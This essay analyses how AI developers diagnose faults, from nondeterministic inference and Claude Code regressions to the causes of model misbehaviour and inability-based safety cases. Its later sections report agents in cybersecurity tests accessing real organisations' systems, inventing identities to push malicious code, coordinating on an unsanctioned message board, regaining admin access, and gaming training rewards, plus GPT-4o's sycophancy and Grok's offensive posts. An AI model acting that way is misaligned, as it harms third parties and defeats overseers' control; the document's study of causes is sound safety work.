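Later projects have confirmed the result and reduced the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, in which the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always produced one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of SGLang's deterministic mode at about 34%. It also describes *LLM-42* (2026), which guarantees identical results only for the requests that need them, by checking the generated text and redoing any part that fails.

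Factors other than batch size can also cause variation. Many large models send each token to a few of their specialised sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of sub-networks can depend on other people's requests in the same batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work showing that the number and type of GPUs and the arithmetic precision can change a reasoning model's benchmark score, even when the model always picks the most likely token.

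Because answers normally vary between attempts, a different answer on the second attempt is not evidence of a fault. This variation also makes real faults harder to notice, because engineers who expect mismatches have little reason to investigate one. If the system is deterministic, a single mismatch on the same hardware and software shows that something is wrong. Requiring identical results at every batch size should also have exposed Anthropic's sampling bug, which appeared only at some batch sizes. But determinism doesn't make answers correct, because a bug that acts the same way every time passes such a comparison. It also doesn't give identical results across Trainium chips, GPUs and TPUs.

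### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic attributed the complaints of spring 2026 to a different source, three changes to Claude Code and its supporting software. Two were meant to make the tool respond faster, and one to make its answers shorter.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long Claude thinks before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and later made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

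On 26 March, engineers changed how Claude Code handled sessions resumed after more than an hour idle. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning at each turn, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. The change was meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug caused the deletion to repeat at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude repeated itself, seemed forgetful and chose odd tools.

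The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One involved server-side message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

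Suppose the display change suppressed the bug in nine sessions out of ten, and one test session in five sat idle for over an hour. Only one session in 50 could then have shown the fault. A team that tried 30 sessions would have had about a 45% chance of encountering it, and would still have had to recognise the forgetfulness as a bug.

These idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, were common for Willison (2026), who had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. The Therac-25's testers similarly missed a condition that arose in ordinary use, because they edited prescriptions more slowly than an experienced operator did.

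The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction for Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic did not publish the size of that test or how many others it ran. Going by the tracker's thresholds, a single comparison needs roughly 800 tasks before a 3% change is significant. If engineers run 20 tests on a harmless change, one will probably look significant by chance. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models. The evidence is still moderate, but it was enough to justify deleting a sentence.

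### The evidence for excluding the serving layer

In the April postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it was "able to immediately confirm that our API and inference layer were unaffected". The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, and the inference layer is the part of the serving system that runs the model. Anthropic published no evidence for this exclusion, and described no test, comparison or search of its records. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a post from a company account that repeats the claim and adds that the models had not regressed, again without explaining how the company knew.

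The claim may well be true. After 2025, Anthropic promised to test its live systems continuously. If it had done so, engineers could have checked several months of results in minutes. They might also have confirmed that nobody had changed the serving software. Customers who used the same models through the API, without Claude Code, would have been a good comparison group, because a serving fault should have affected them too. The results of any of these checks would be worth publishing.

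But there is reason to doubt how strong the evidence was for ruling out the serving layer "immediately". Anthropic admits that neither its tests nor its staff's own use of Claude Code initially reproduced the three faults it later found. If it used the same tests to rule out the serving layer, they were unlikely to detect a fault there, and a clean result should hardly have lowered anyone's suspicion.

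The three causes Anthropic identified may also not fully explain the early complaints. Anthropic started investigating reports in early March, but until 26 March only one of the causes was in effect, the lower effort setting, which had produced slightly worse answers in its tests. Perhaps that was enough, or perhaps users were more sensitive to the change than the tests were. Anthropic does not discuss the question, and the 2025 episode had shown that several faults can act at once.

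The API was also involved in the March bug. On every turn, Claude Code sent the API an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning, and the API did so. The API met its specification, and people who used it directly had no problem, so "unaffected" is fair in that sense.

OpenAI gave readers more detail when users complained about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, by Tibo and the Codex team (2025), lists what the team checked. They tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines. They reviewed more than 100 changes to the API software and compared the exact tokens it had sent to the model over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks, which further analysis suggested were harmless. They also found a sampling bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25%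 of sessions.

*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the Codex user johnzfitch, describes a fault that even this search missed. The fault shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Codex was deleting settings that some programs need to find their fast mathematical libraries, so those programs ran many times slower. OpenAI had tested every version of the tool from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty 0.43, and found equal performance. The fault affected only computers with particular library set-ups, which the test machines presumably lacked. The user found the cause in January 2026. Because OpenAI had said what it tested, an outsider can see why those tests could miss this fault.

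Anthropic's statement that "we never intentionally degrade our models" is a different kind of exclusion because it concerns motive, which no benchmark can confirm. The lower effort setting was a deliberate, announced compromise. In June 2026, however, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model with hidden safeguards that limited its help with some AI research. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), the company withdrew them on 10 June and admitted that it should have told users. The safeguards were meant to stop people from using Claude to develop rival models, so they do not show that Anthropic reduces quality to save money, but they do show that users cannot treat such a general assurance as technical evidence.

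Outsiders had almost no chance of detecting those limits with an ordinary benchmark. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives the company's estimate that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Even if every affected answer had dropped from full marks to zero, the average score would have fallen by only 0.03 points. Testers also had trouble telling which model they were testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to the less capable Opus 4.8.

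### What user reports add

Users found both sets of problems before Anthropic's tests did. But Willison observed in 2025 that claims of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish either wave of reports from normal variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, its engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

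User reports are most useful when they include a specific example. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so a report may be the only record they can examine. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. They could then look for complaints concentrated on one machine or version instead of counting unhappy users.

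Users are less reliable about causes. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed her Claude Code logs, which covered 6,852 sessions according to Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget*. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she found a strong correlation between worse performance and a change that hid Claude's thinking from users. An Anthropic engineer who posts as bcherny replied that this was a "UI-only change" that did not affect the thinking itself.

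Laurenzo was right that something had got worse, and the lower effort setting could instead explain at least part of what she saw. But the engineer's reply was less conclusive than it sounds. A change to the display of thinking, possibly the same one, did alter how Claude Code behaved. It had the helpful side effect of suppressing the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers who exclude a change because it only affects the display are assuming that the program's parts are as separate as its design suggests.

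### Canary releases and rollbacks

In a canary release, engineers give a new version to a small group first and watch for trouble. This limits how many people a fault can harm but does not make the fault easier to detect. If engineers compare 10,000 answers from the canary group with 10,000 from everyone else, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, still more than three times the 0.16-point drop in the earlier example.

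A canary can also miss faults that appear only under full-scale conditions. A lightly loaded group of servers may never produce the batch size that triggers a bug. The misrouting became serious only when a second change interacted with the first, so a trial of the first change alone would have revealed at most the milder problem. In 2026, many Anthropic employees were using a version of Claude Code for testing new features, which made them a poor canary group for the public version. The company has promised to move more of them to the public version and to release riskier changes gradually.

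Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in which Anthropic released the riskiest changes to employees first. The team merged more than 3,000 changes to its website and desktop app and reported no customer-facing incident. By the rule of three, that supports an incident rate below about one in 1,000 changes, provided someone would have noticed an incident by the time of the report. To measure speed, the team also replaced noisy timings with counts of processor instructions, which are the same on every run.

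A rollback, which restores the previous version, can provide better evidence because it is a deliberate change to one thing. In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a user of a Google programming tool describes rolling back, updating again and rolling back once more. The fault was present both times on the new version and absent both times on the old one. If the fault had occurred at random half the time, the chance of that pattern would have been one in 16. A single rollback followed by fewer complaints is much weaker evidence, particularly if engineers are repairing other things in the same week.

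Anthropic's rollback on Sonnet 4 could provide hardly any evidence of this kind. Its engineers had confirmed the sampling bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 fitted the bug, so they rolled it back on that model too on 12 September. On Sonnet 4 they investigated extensively and never reproduced the bug, but rolled back the code anyway. They had no measured symptom to compare before and after the rollback, so they could not learn whether the bug had ever affected Sonnet 4. They could not have learned this from a fall in complaints either, because they had also stopped the token corruption on 2 September and begun correcting the misrouting on 4 September.

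On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 as affected by what seems to be the same bug. In its postmortem eight days later, the company said only that it believed the bug could have affected some Sonnet 4 requests, which is all its evidence supports.

The rollback was still the right decision. The bug was real, and Anthropic had no strong reason to think the sampling code containing it was harmless on Sonnet 4. Because the bug's appearance depended on batch size and debugging tools, failure to reproduce it was weak evidence of its absence. The decision also had little downside, because engineers discovered that finding the top tokens exactly was no longer much slower than the approximate method, and they switched to the exact one.

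## Training, instructions or test set-up as the cause of AI misbehaviour

The software that serves an AI model can work as its engineers intended while the model still produces flattery, antisemitic posts or an attack on a stranger's computers. The cause may then be the model's training, the instructions it received, or its environment, such as a badly configured test. Since 2025, AI companies have blamed each of these for at least one incident, and have sometimes ruled out one of the others on weak evidence.

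Training covers everything that sets the model's weights. It usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The main instructions are in the system prompt, a text the developer puts before every conversation. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it act over many steps. Its environment is everything those tools can reach.

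### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to separate these possible causes is a swap test. Engineers hold the model fixed and change its instructions or environment, then hold those fixed and change the model. They have to run each combination many times, because the same model often responds differently to the same prompt.

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's model and its system prompt in the same week, and the chatbot starts insulting people. Engineers hold 1,000 test conversations with each of the four combinations and count the insults (the figures are invented):

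| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 0 |
| New model | 0 | 40 |

The insults stop if an engineer restores either the old instructions or the old model, so two engineers who each try one of these fixes will blame different components. Each has found something the insults depend on, but neither has a reason to exclude the other component. Asking what share of the blame each component deserves is also pointless, because either fix alone prevents all 40 insults.

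Replacing a component can therefore rule it out as a cause only if the misbehaviour continues without it. If a different model produces about 40 insults under the new instructions, the original model isn't needed to explain them. If the insults stop, that is evidence that the original model contributed to them, but the instructions may also have contributed. Engineers can easily get this backwards by changing the prompt, seeing the behaviour disappear and concluding that the model was not at fault.

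If the misbehaviour persists after a component is swapped, the original component may still be at fault, because the replacement may have the same fault. An earlier version of a model, for example, may have learned the same habit from the same data, so a model from another developer is often a better substitute. The zeros in the table can also mislead, because by the rule of three they are compatible with 3,000 insults a day from a chatbot that holds a million conversations daily.

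### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and no test that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable test results and launched the update, a decision it later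 described as wrong.

The A/B result may have been misleading, because people often prefer agreeable answers and a flattering model can therefore do better in such a test than a sound one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose OpenAI had started with a 30% suspicion of sycophancy, and that a sycophantic update passes the A/B test 90% of the time and a sound one 70% of the time. A pass should then have raised the suspicion to about 36%. The testers' vague unease could easily have been better evidence. If experts feel uneasy about half of sycophantic updates and one in ten sound ones, and their unease is otherwise unrelated to the A/B result, it should have raised the suspicion from 36% to about 73%. This example shows why many good scores should not automatically outweigh a complaint that nobody can quantify.

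OpenAI then changed the two main suspected causes, the system prompt and the model, in turn. Late on Sunday 27 April, engineers rewrote the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The earlier model gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem but does not show which part of the update did.

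The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales". One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

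The two-by-two table applies here too, with changes to training in place of the model and the instructions. Engineers who test each change separately never see what the changes do together. Three changes can be combined in eight ways and ten changes in 1,024, and each combination needs its own training run, so no company will test them all. OpenAI doesn't describe any retraining to find out which combination caused the flattery, and its evidence supports saying only that the changes "may have" contributed to it.

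### What xAI excluded after Grok's offensive posts

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic and other offensive replies on X. In a statement reposted by *Groks instructies*, xAI said that the root cause was an update to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", which was "independent of the underlying language model". The update was active for 16 hours and contained old code that made Grok susceptible to influence from the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI removed the code and restructured the whole system.

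xAI also said how it had narrowed down the cause. Willison (2025) quotes its account of "multiple ablations and experiments", an ablation being a test in which engineers remove one part and see what changes. The company blamed three lines of Grok's instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post, and the third to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to please, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

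Experiments of this kind hold the model fixed and vary the instructions, so they can't show that the model was irrelevant. xAI gave no figures, but its experiments may well have shown that the three lines were needed for the offensive replies. Two months earlier, OpenAI had used a new system prompt to restrain GPT-4o even though it blamed the fault on training, so a problem that is fixed by changing the prompt could have come from the prompt or the model.

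"Independent" could mean, more narrowly, that nobody had changed the model just before the posts began. That is easy to check if a company records which weights are running. But in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers refer to an update to Grok on 4 July, four days before the incident. If that update included new weights, xAI would need to show that the old weights behaved just as badly under the same instructions. The lawmakers also asked whether tests before that update, or before a May update that preceded Holocaust denial by Grok, had shown any warning signs. xAI had blamed the May episode on an unauthorised modification.

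To support the broader exclusion, xAI could restore the old code and the three lines, feed in the threads that had drawn offensive replies, and replace Grok with other models, including earlier versions of Grok and models from other companies. People who do not know which model wrote each reply would then score the replies for offensiveness. If all the models were about equally offensive, Grok's training would not be needed to explain the posts. If Grok produced abuse in 20 of 100 threads and the others produced none, its training would be part of the cause. The second result seems more likely because none of the three lines mentions Jews or asks for hatred, so that content has to come from the model.

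The reverse swap would keep Grok and replace the code. Engineers would show the model the same threads under the repaired system. This would test whether the repair works, but it would not show how much the model contributed to the original misbehaviour.

A separate fault in the same month shows that a company can change a prompt and still attribute the fault partly to the model. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that when someone asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. xAI changed the prompts to mitigate this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI also said "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Another fault began when Grok 4 was asked its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".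 Removing a bad line from a prompt does not remove the posts that the line led the model to publish, and the next version can encounter those posts.

### Whether a misconfigured test clears the model

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that AI agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, an agent must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers usually switch off the filters that prevent misuse to measure the model's full capabilities.

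Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the tests did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built them. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend.

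The set-up was certainly part of the cause, since Claude could not have entered real systems without a connection to them. The false statement in the prompt is also a real excuse, because an agent told that it is in a simulation has some reason to treat a convincing website as part of it, and designers of such tests often include realistic details. But by the logic of the swap test, showing that the set-up was necessary does not rule out the model as a cause, and Anthropic's own evidence suggests that the models mattered too.

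| Model | Runs | What it did once there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Reasoned that its action would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing in the simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

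The excuse is weakest for Opus 4.7. It did not stop in any of its four runs, though it reasoned in only two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. Anthropic said it would focus more training on this, so it has not really excluded training as a cause.

Anthropic noted that the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. Each model faced a different scenario, so the model and the environment changed together, and the two newer models had only one run each. If the research model stopped only half the time, a single run would still have had an even chance of making it look well behaved. Running all three models through all three scenarios many times, with a simulated internet, would address both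 problems. Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope. This is plausible, and engineers could easily test it by varying the prompt.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, probably understates how often Claude attacks a real system when it encounters one, because most of those runs presumably never encountered one. To measure that tendency, investigators would need to count, for each model, the runs in which an agent found a real system it could attack. Without those counts, four runs by Opus 4.7 and one by Mythos 5 do not show which model is more likely to misbehave.

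### Nine runs in 43 against one in 35

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published better figures for comparing models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The agents were deliberately given access to the open internet, and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

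Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This ratio does not measure how dangerous the models are relative to each other, because an agent that begins an attack usually takes several steps, and AISI did not run the two models equally often. The right unit is the run. Of the ten runs that contained unsanctioned actions, nine involved Mythos and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
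|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one of the ten bad runs less than 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 cases arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos. If the nine Mythos runs go back to only two independent starts, the comparison is two against one, which is very little evidence of a difference between the models. The figures are some evidence that Mythos was more likely to misbehave in this set-up, but much weaker evidence than the percentages imply.

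The clean results of the other five models are even weaker evidence, because each model had about nine runs. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos would have about a 12% chance of completing nine independent runs without an incident.

AISI gives several explanations for the behaviour, including persistent agents, open internet access and the lack of any instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI says this mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

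That argument has the right form, since the misbehaviour continued after the suspected cause was gone, but the contact between agents weakens it. An agent with a correct prompt might have come across material left by an agent with a faulty one, in which case the faulty prompt would have contributed to both runs. AISI could settle this by checking whether any agent with a correct prompt misbehaved before it encountered another agent's work. It could also publish the number of good and bad runs for each combination of model and prompt.

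Willison (2026) attributes the attacks almost entirely to the set-up, calling it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. The set-up made the attacks possible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI found no such behaviour in the other 112 runs, which also had open internet access. Something else, whether the model, the prompt, an earlier agent's messages or chance, determined which runs included attacks.

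### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI blamed its own training more openly than Anthropic did. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in to habits learned in training, tasks that may have had no solution, and the absence of safeguards that the company uses in its products. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents used an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to work separately.

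The evidence about the tasks is strong but limited. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This does not show that the 198 tasks are impossible, because the failure to find a solution, like the failure to find a fault, does not prove that none exists. It also does not separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of the time agents spent on it, and OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the board. A better test would give the same agents the same tasks and a clear way to report that a task seems impossible.

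As in Anthropic's tests, a false belief contributed to the agents' behaviour. Many agents already had an answer that would have scored, but thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so their continued attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

OpenAI ran half of a swap test on the missing safeguards. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. Using the harness and system prompt from one of its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary, and names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. The effect is so large that it probably holds despite these problems. The result shows that instructions and harness can restrain this behaviour, as a new system prompt was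 meant to restrain GPT-4o, but not that the model was sound.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too little. OpenAI does not give the original rate. If half of the agents had misbehaved before, 1 in 200 would do so afterwards, which is six agents out of 1,200. Six could be enough to start the same misbehaviour again, because agents influenced one another in July. One of them dropped its objections to an unauthorised action after another posted "GO" on the board.

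The other half of the test would put different models into the same bare environment. The incident provides a little evidence of this kind. An internal research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Days later, a third model with different post-training (the later stages that shape much of a model's behaviour) regained administrator access to an OpenAI system using material that earlier agents had left behind. The behaviour was therefore not peculiar to one set of weights, which suggests that the cause was the environment or something common to the way OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI's description of the models' roles does not give the number of runs each had, so a reader cannot judge from it whether the internal research model was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

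Some agents read the message board and refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Since the same kind of agent in the same surroundings could either join in or refuse, a single run with a replacement model could not establish whether the original model caused the misbehaviour.

OpenAI's technical report describes the episode as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Like the conditions listed in NASA's report on Toyota, these may not be independent. One badly designed task can bring about all three, because an agent with an impossible task works for longer, has more time to find the message board and has more reason to ask for help there.

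### Finding the training that taught a habit

OpenAI bases its argument that its own training was at fault on a review of past training records. During one run that contributed to the internal research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside the limits of their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it copied the original and received a high score.

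Several of these habits seem to have begun with broken tasks. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally set an agent an impossible task in training. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked files, but it had no internet access. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for a similar task left a note asking other agents for it. A misconfigured task in a single test affects one result, but if training rewards the model for getting round it, the effect can become part of the model's weights. The set-up and the training can then both be causes of the same event.

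Engineers usually find out when a model picked up a habit by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They give every copy the same tasks, instructions and tools. If the habit is absent from one copy and present in the next, they can look for its cause in the training between the two. OpenAI's trend is weaker evidence because it comes from what agents did during training, not from a fixed set of tasks given to every copy. The mix of tasks, or how many of them were broken, may have changed during that time.

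Even in a proper comparison, engineers need about 2,300 runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that misbehaves in 1% of runs from one that misbehaves in 2%. They also have to reproduce the circumstances that trigger the misbehaviour, and a copy tested alone might never show misbehaviour that depends on messages from other agents. Engineers also can't easily tell from the comparison whether a model has gained a new inclination or a new ability, because it may have been inclined to break the rules from early in training and become skilled enough to succeed only later.

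A more direct test is to remove the suspected data or reward and train the model again. If the habit does not reappear, whatever was removed was probably needed to produce it. But Ma and colleagues found that ordinary variation between training runs can also change behaviour. Suppose a habit develops by chance in half of all training runs with a certain reward. One clean run without the reward is then weak evidence that the reward was the cause, because half of the runs with it would also have been clean. If the reward made no difference, five clean runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Nobody is likely to train a frontier model five times to answer one question, and a smaller model may never develop the habit.

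If the habit does reappear, engineers can make the opposite mistake and clear a component that contributes to it. Suppose that training on either of two groups of tasks is enough to make an agent cheat. An engineer who removes one group at a time will see the agent cheat both times and wrongly clear both groups. Removing them together avoids this mistake, but the engineer has to suspect both groups first.

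OpenAI concluded only that reinforcing its agents' habits "may have contributed" to their later behaviour, and was just as tentative about GPT-4o. Both explanations are believable because a company gains little by blaming its own training, but no retraining experiment supports either.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Most of the training that OpenAI blames took place in May and June, before either period began. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but the claim that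 training caused their behaviour still depends on OpenAI's own review.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need the old model, its saved copies, and the tasks and rewards used to train it. By the end of July, OpenAI had stopped using the internal research model and moved the affected copies to restricted storage. If it also kept the training tasks and rewards, investigators could still run the missing half of the swap test in a properly sealed environment.

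## AI safety cases that rest on finding no dangerous capability

Before releasing a model, a developer has to argue about harm that nobody has seen yet. The simplest argument, called an inability argument, is that the model isn't capable of causing that harm. The evidence is usually a set of tests in which engineers tried and failed to get the model to do something dangerous, so the argument depends on their not having found a dangerous capability.

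Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave the argument its standard form. They compare a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant and can't steal it. In a control argument, he is in jail, meaning that safeguards stop a capable model from doing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, he is free and able to steal but won't. They expected developers to rely on inability first and to need the other arguments as models became more powerful.

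### From a threat to a failed test

Eight months later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and from AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer chooses a threat, which consists of an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. One example is a person without technical skills who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer should test at least the threats that need the least skill, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
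2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and call for similar skills. For cyberattacks, these are exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of characters in a test system.
3. Engineers set a pass mark by estimating or measuring what people of different skill levels score without the model.
4. They try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They improve the prompts, add tools and fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further on examples of the task done well.
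5. The model still scores below the pass mark.
6. The developer infers that the model cannot raise an unskilled attacker to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Similar results for other threats support the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of known kinds of cyberattack.

Only the score in step 5 is an observation. The inference in step 6 also depends on whether the threats, tasks, pass mark and elicitation were good enough. Suppose that if a model has the dangerous capability, there is an 80% chance that the tasks call on it, and then a 70% chance that the engineers draw it out. The test would detect the capability with probability 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. By the updating rule, a test that finds nothing lowers a 30% suspicion to about 16%.

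Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can easily show that a model has a capability by demonstrating it, but that showing the model lacks one is much harder. They propose adding a margin of safety by also testing the model on easier versions of the task. If it fails those too, it is probably a long way from being able to do the dangerous version. This is much better evidence than a narrow failure, because the conclusion holds even if the engineers haven't found the model's best performance, as long as the improvement they missed is smaller than the margin.

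### How the argument can fail

Weak elicitation is the most obvious defeater. Goemans and colleagues suggested that engineers keep refining prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model seems to fail because it lacks the capability, and further effort brings little improvement. But an attacker may know a technique that the engineers don't, and a government may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would make better training examples. Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a capability if the model could do the task by a different method from the one in the examples. Clymer and colleagues still considered fine-tuning on examples the best available method, but said it was not well understood when it works.

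The proxy tasks may also be unrepresentative. Goemans and colleagues note that developers who want to release a model have a reason to choose tasks it does badly on, and they recommend outside checks on the choice. Even honest engineers can choose tasks that are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. Those were failures of behaviour rather than hidden capabilities, but short tests could miss either.

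Attacks that nobody has thought of are even harder to test for. The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which cover every possible attack by definition, but tests address only the conventional ones. For novel attacks, the developer has to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This is a sensible approach to unforeseen attacks, but it relies on the company's promise to act instead of a claim about the model. Goemans and colleagues raise two doubts about this promise. Harm may happen faster than the company can react, and the company would lose money by withdrawing its product. If it has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model at all.

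An inability argument can also become false after testing. Other people build scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its own work, and better scaffolding can make a model much more capable without changing its weights. Further training can also make it much more capable. The developer therefore needs a margin large enough to cover improvements during a fixed period, and new tests when that period ends.

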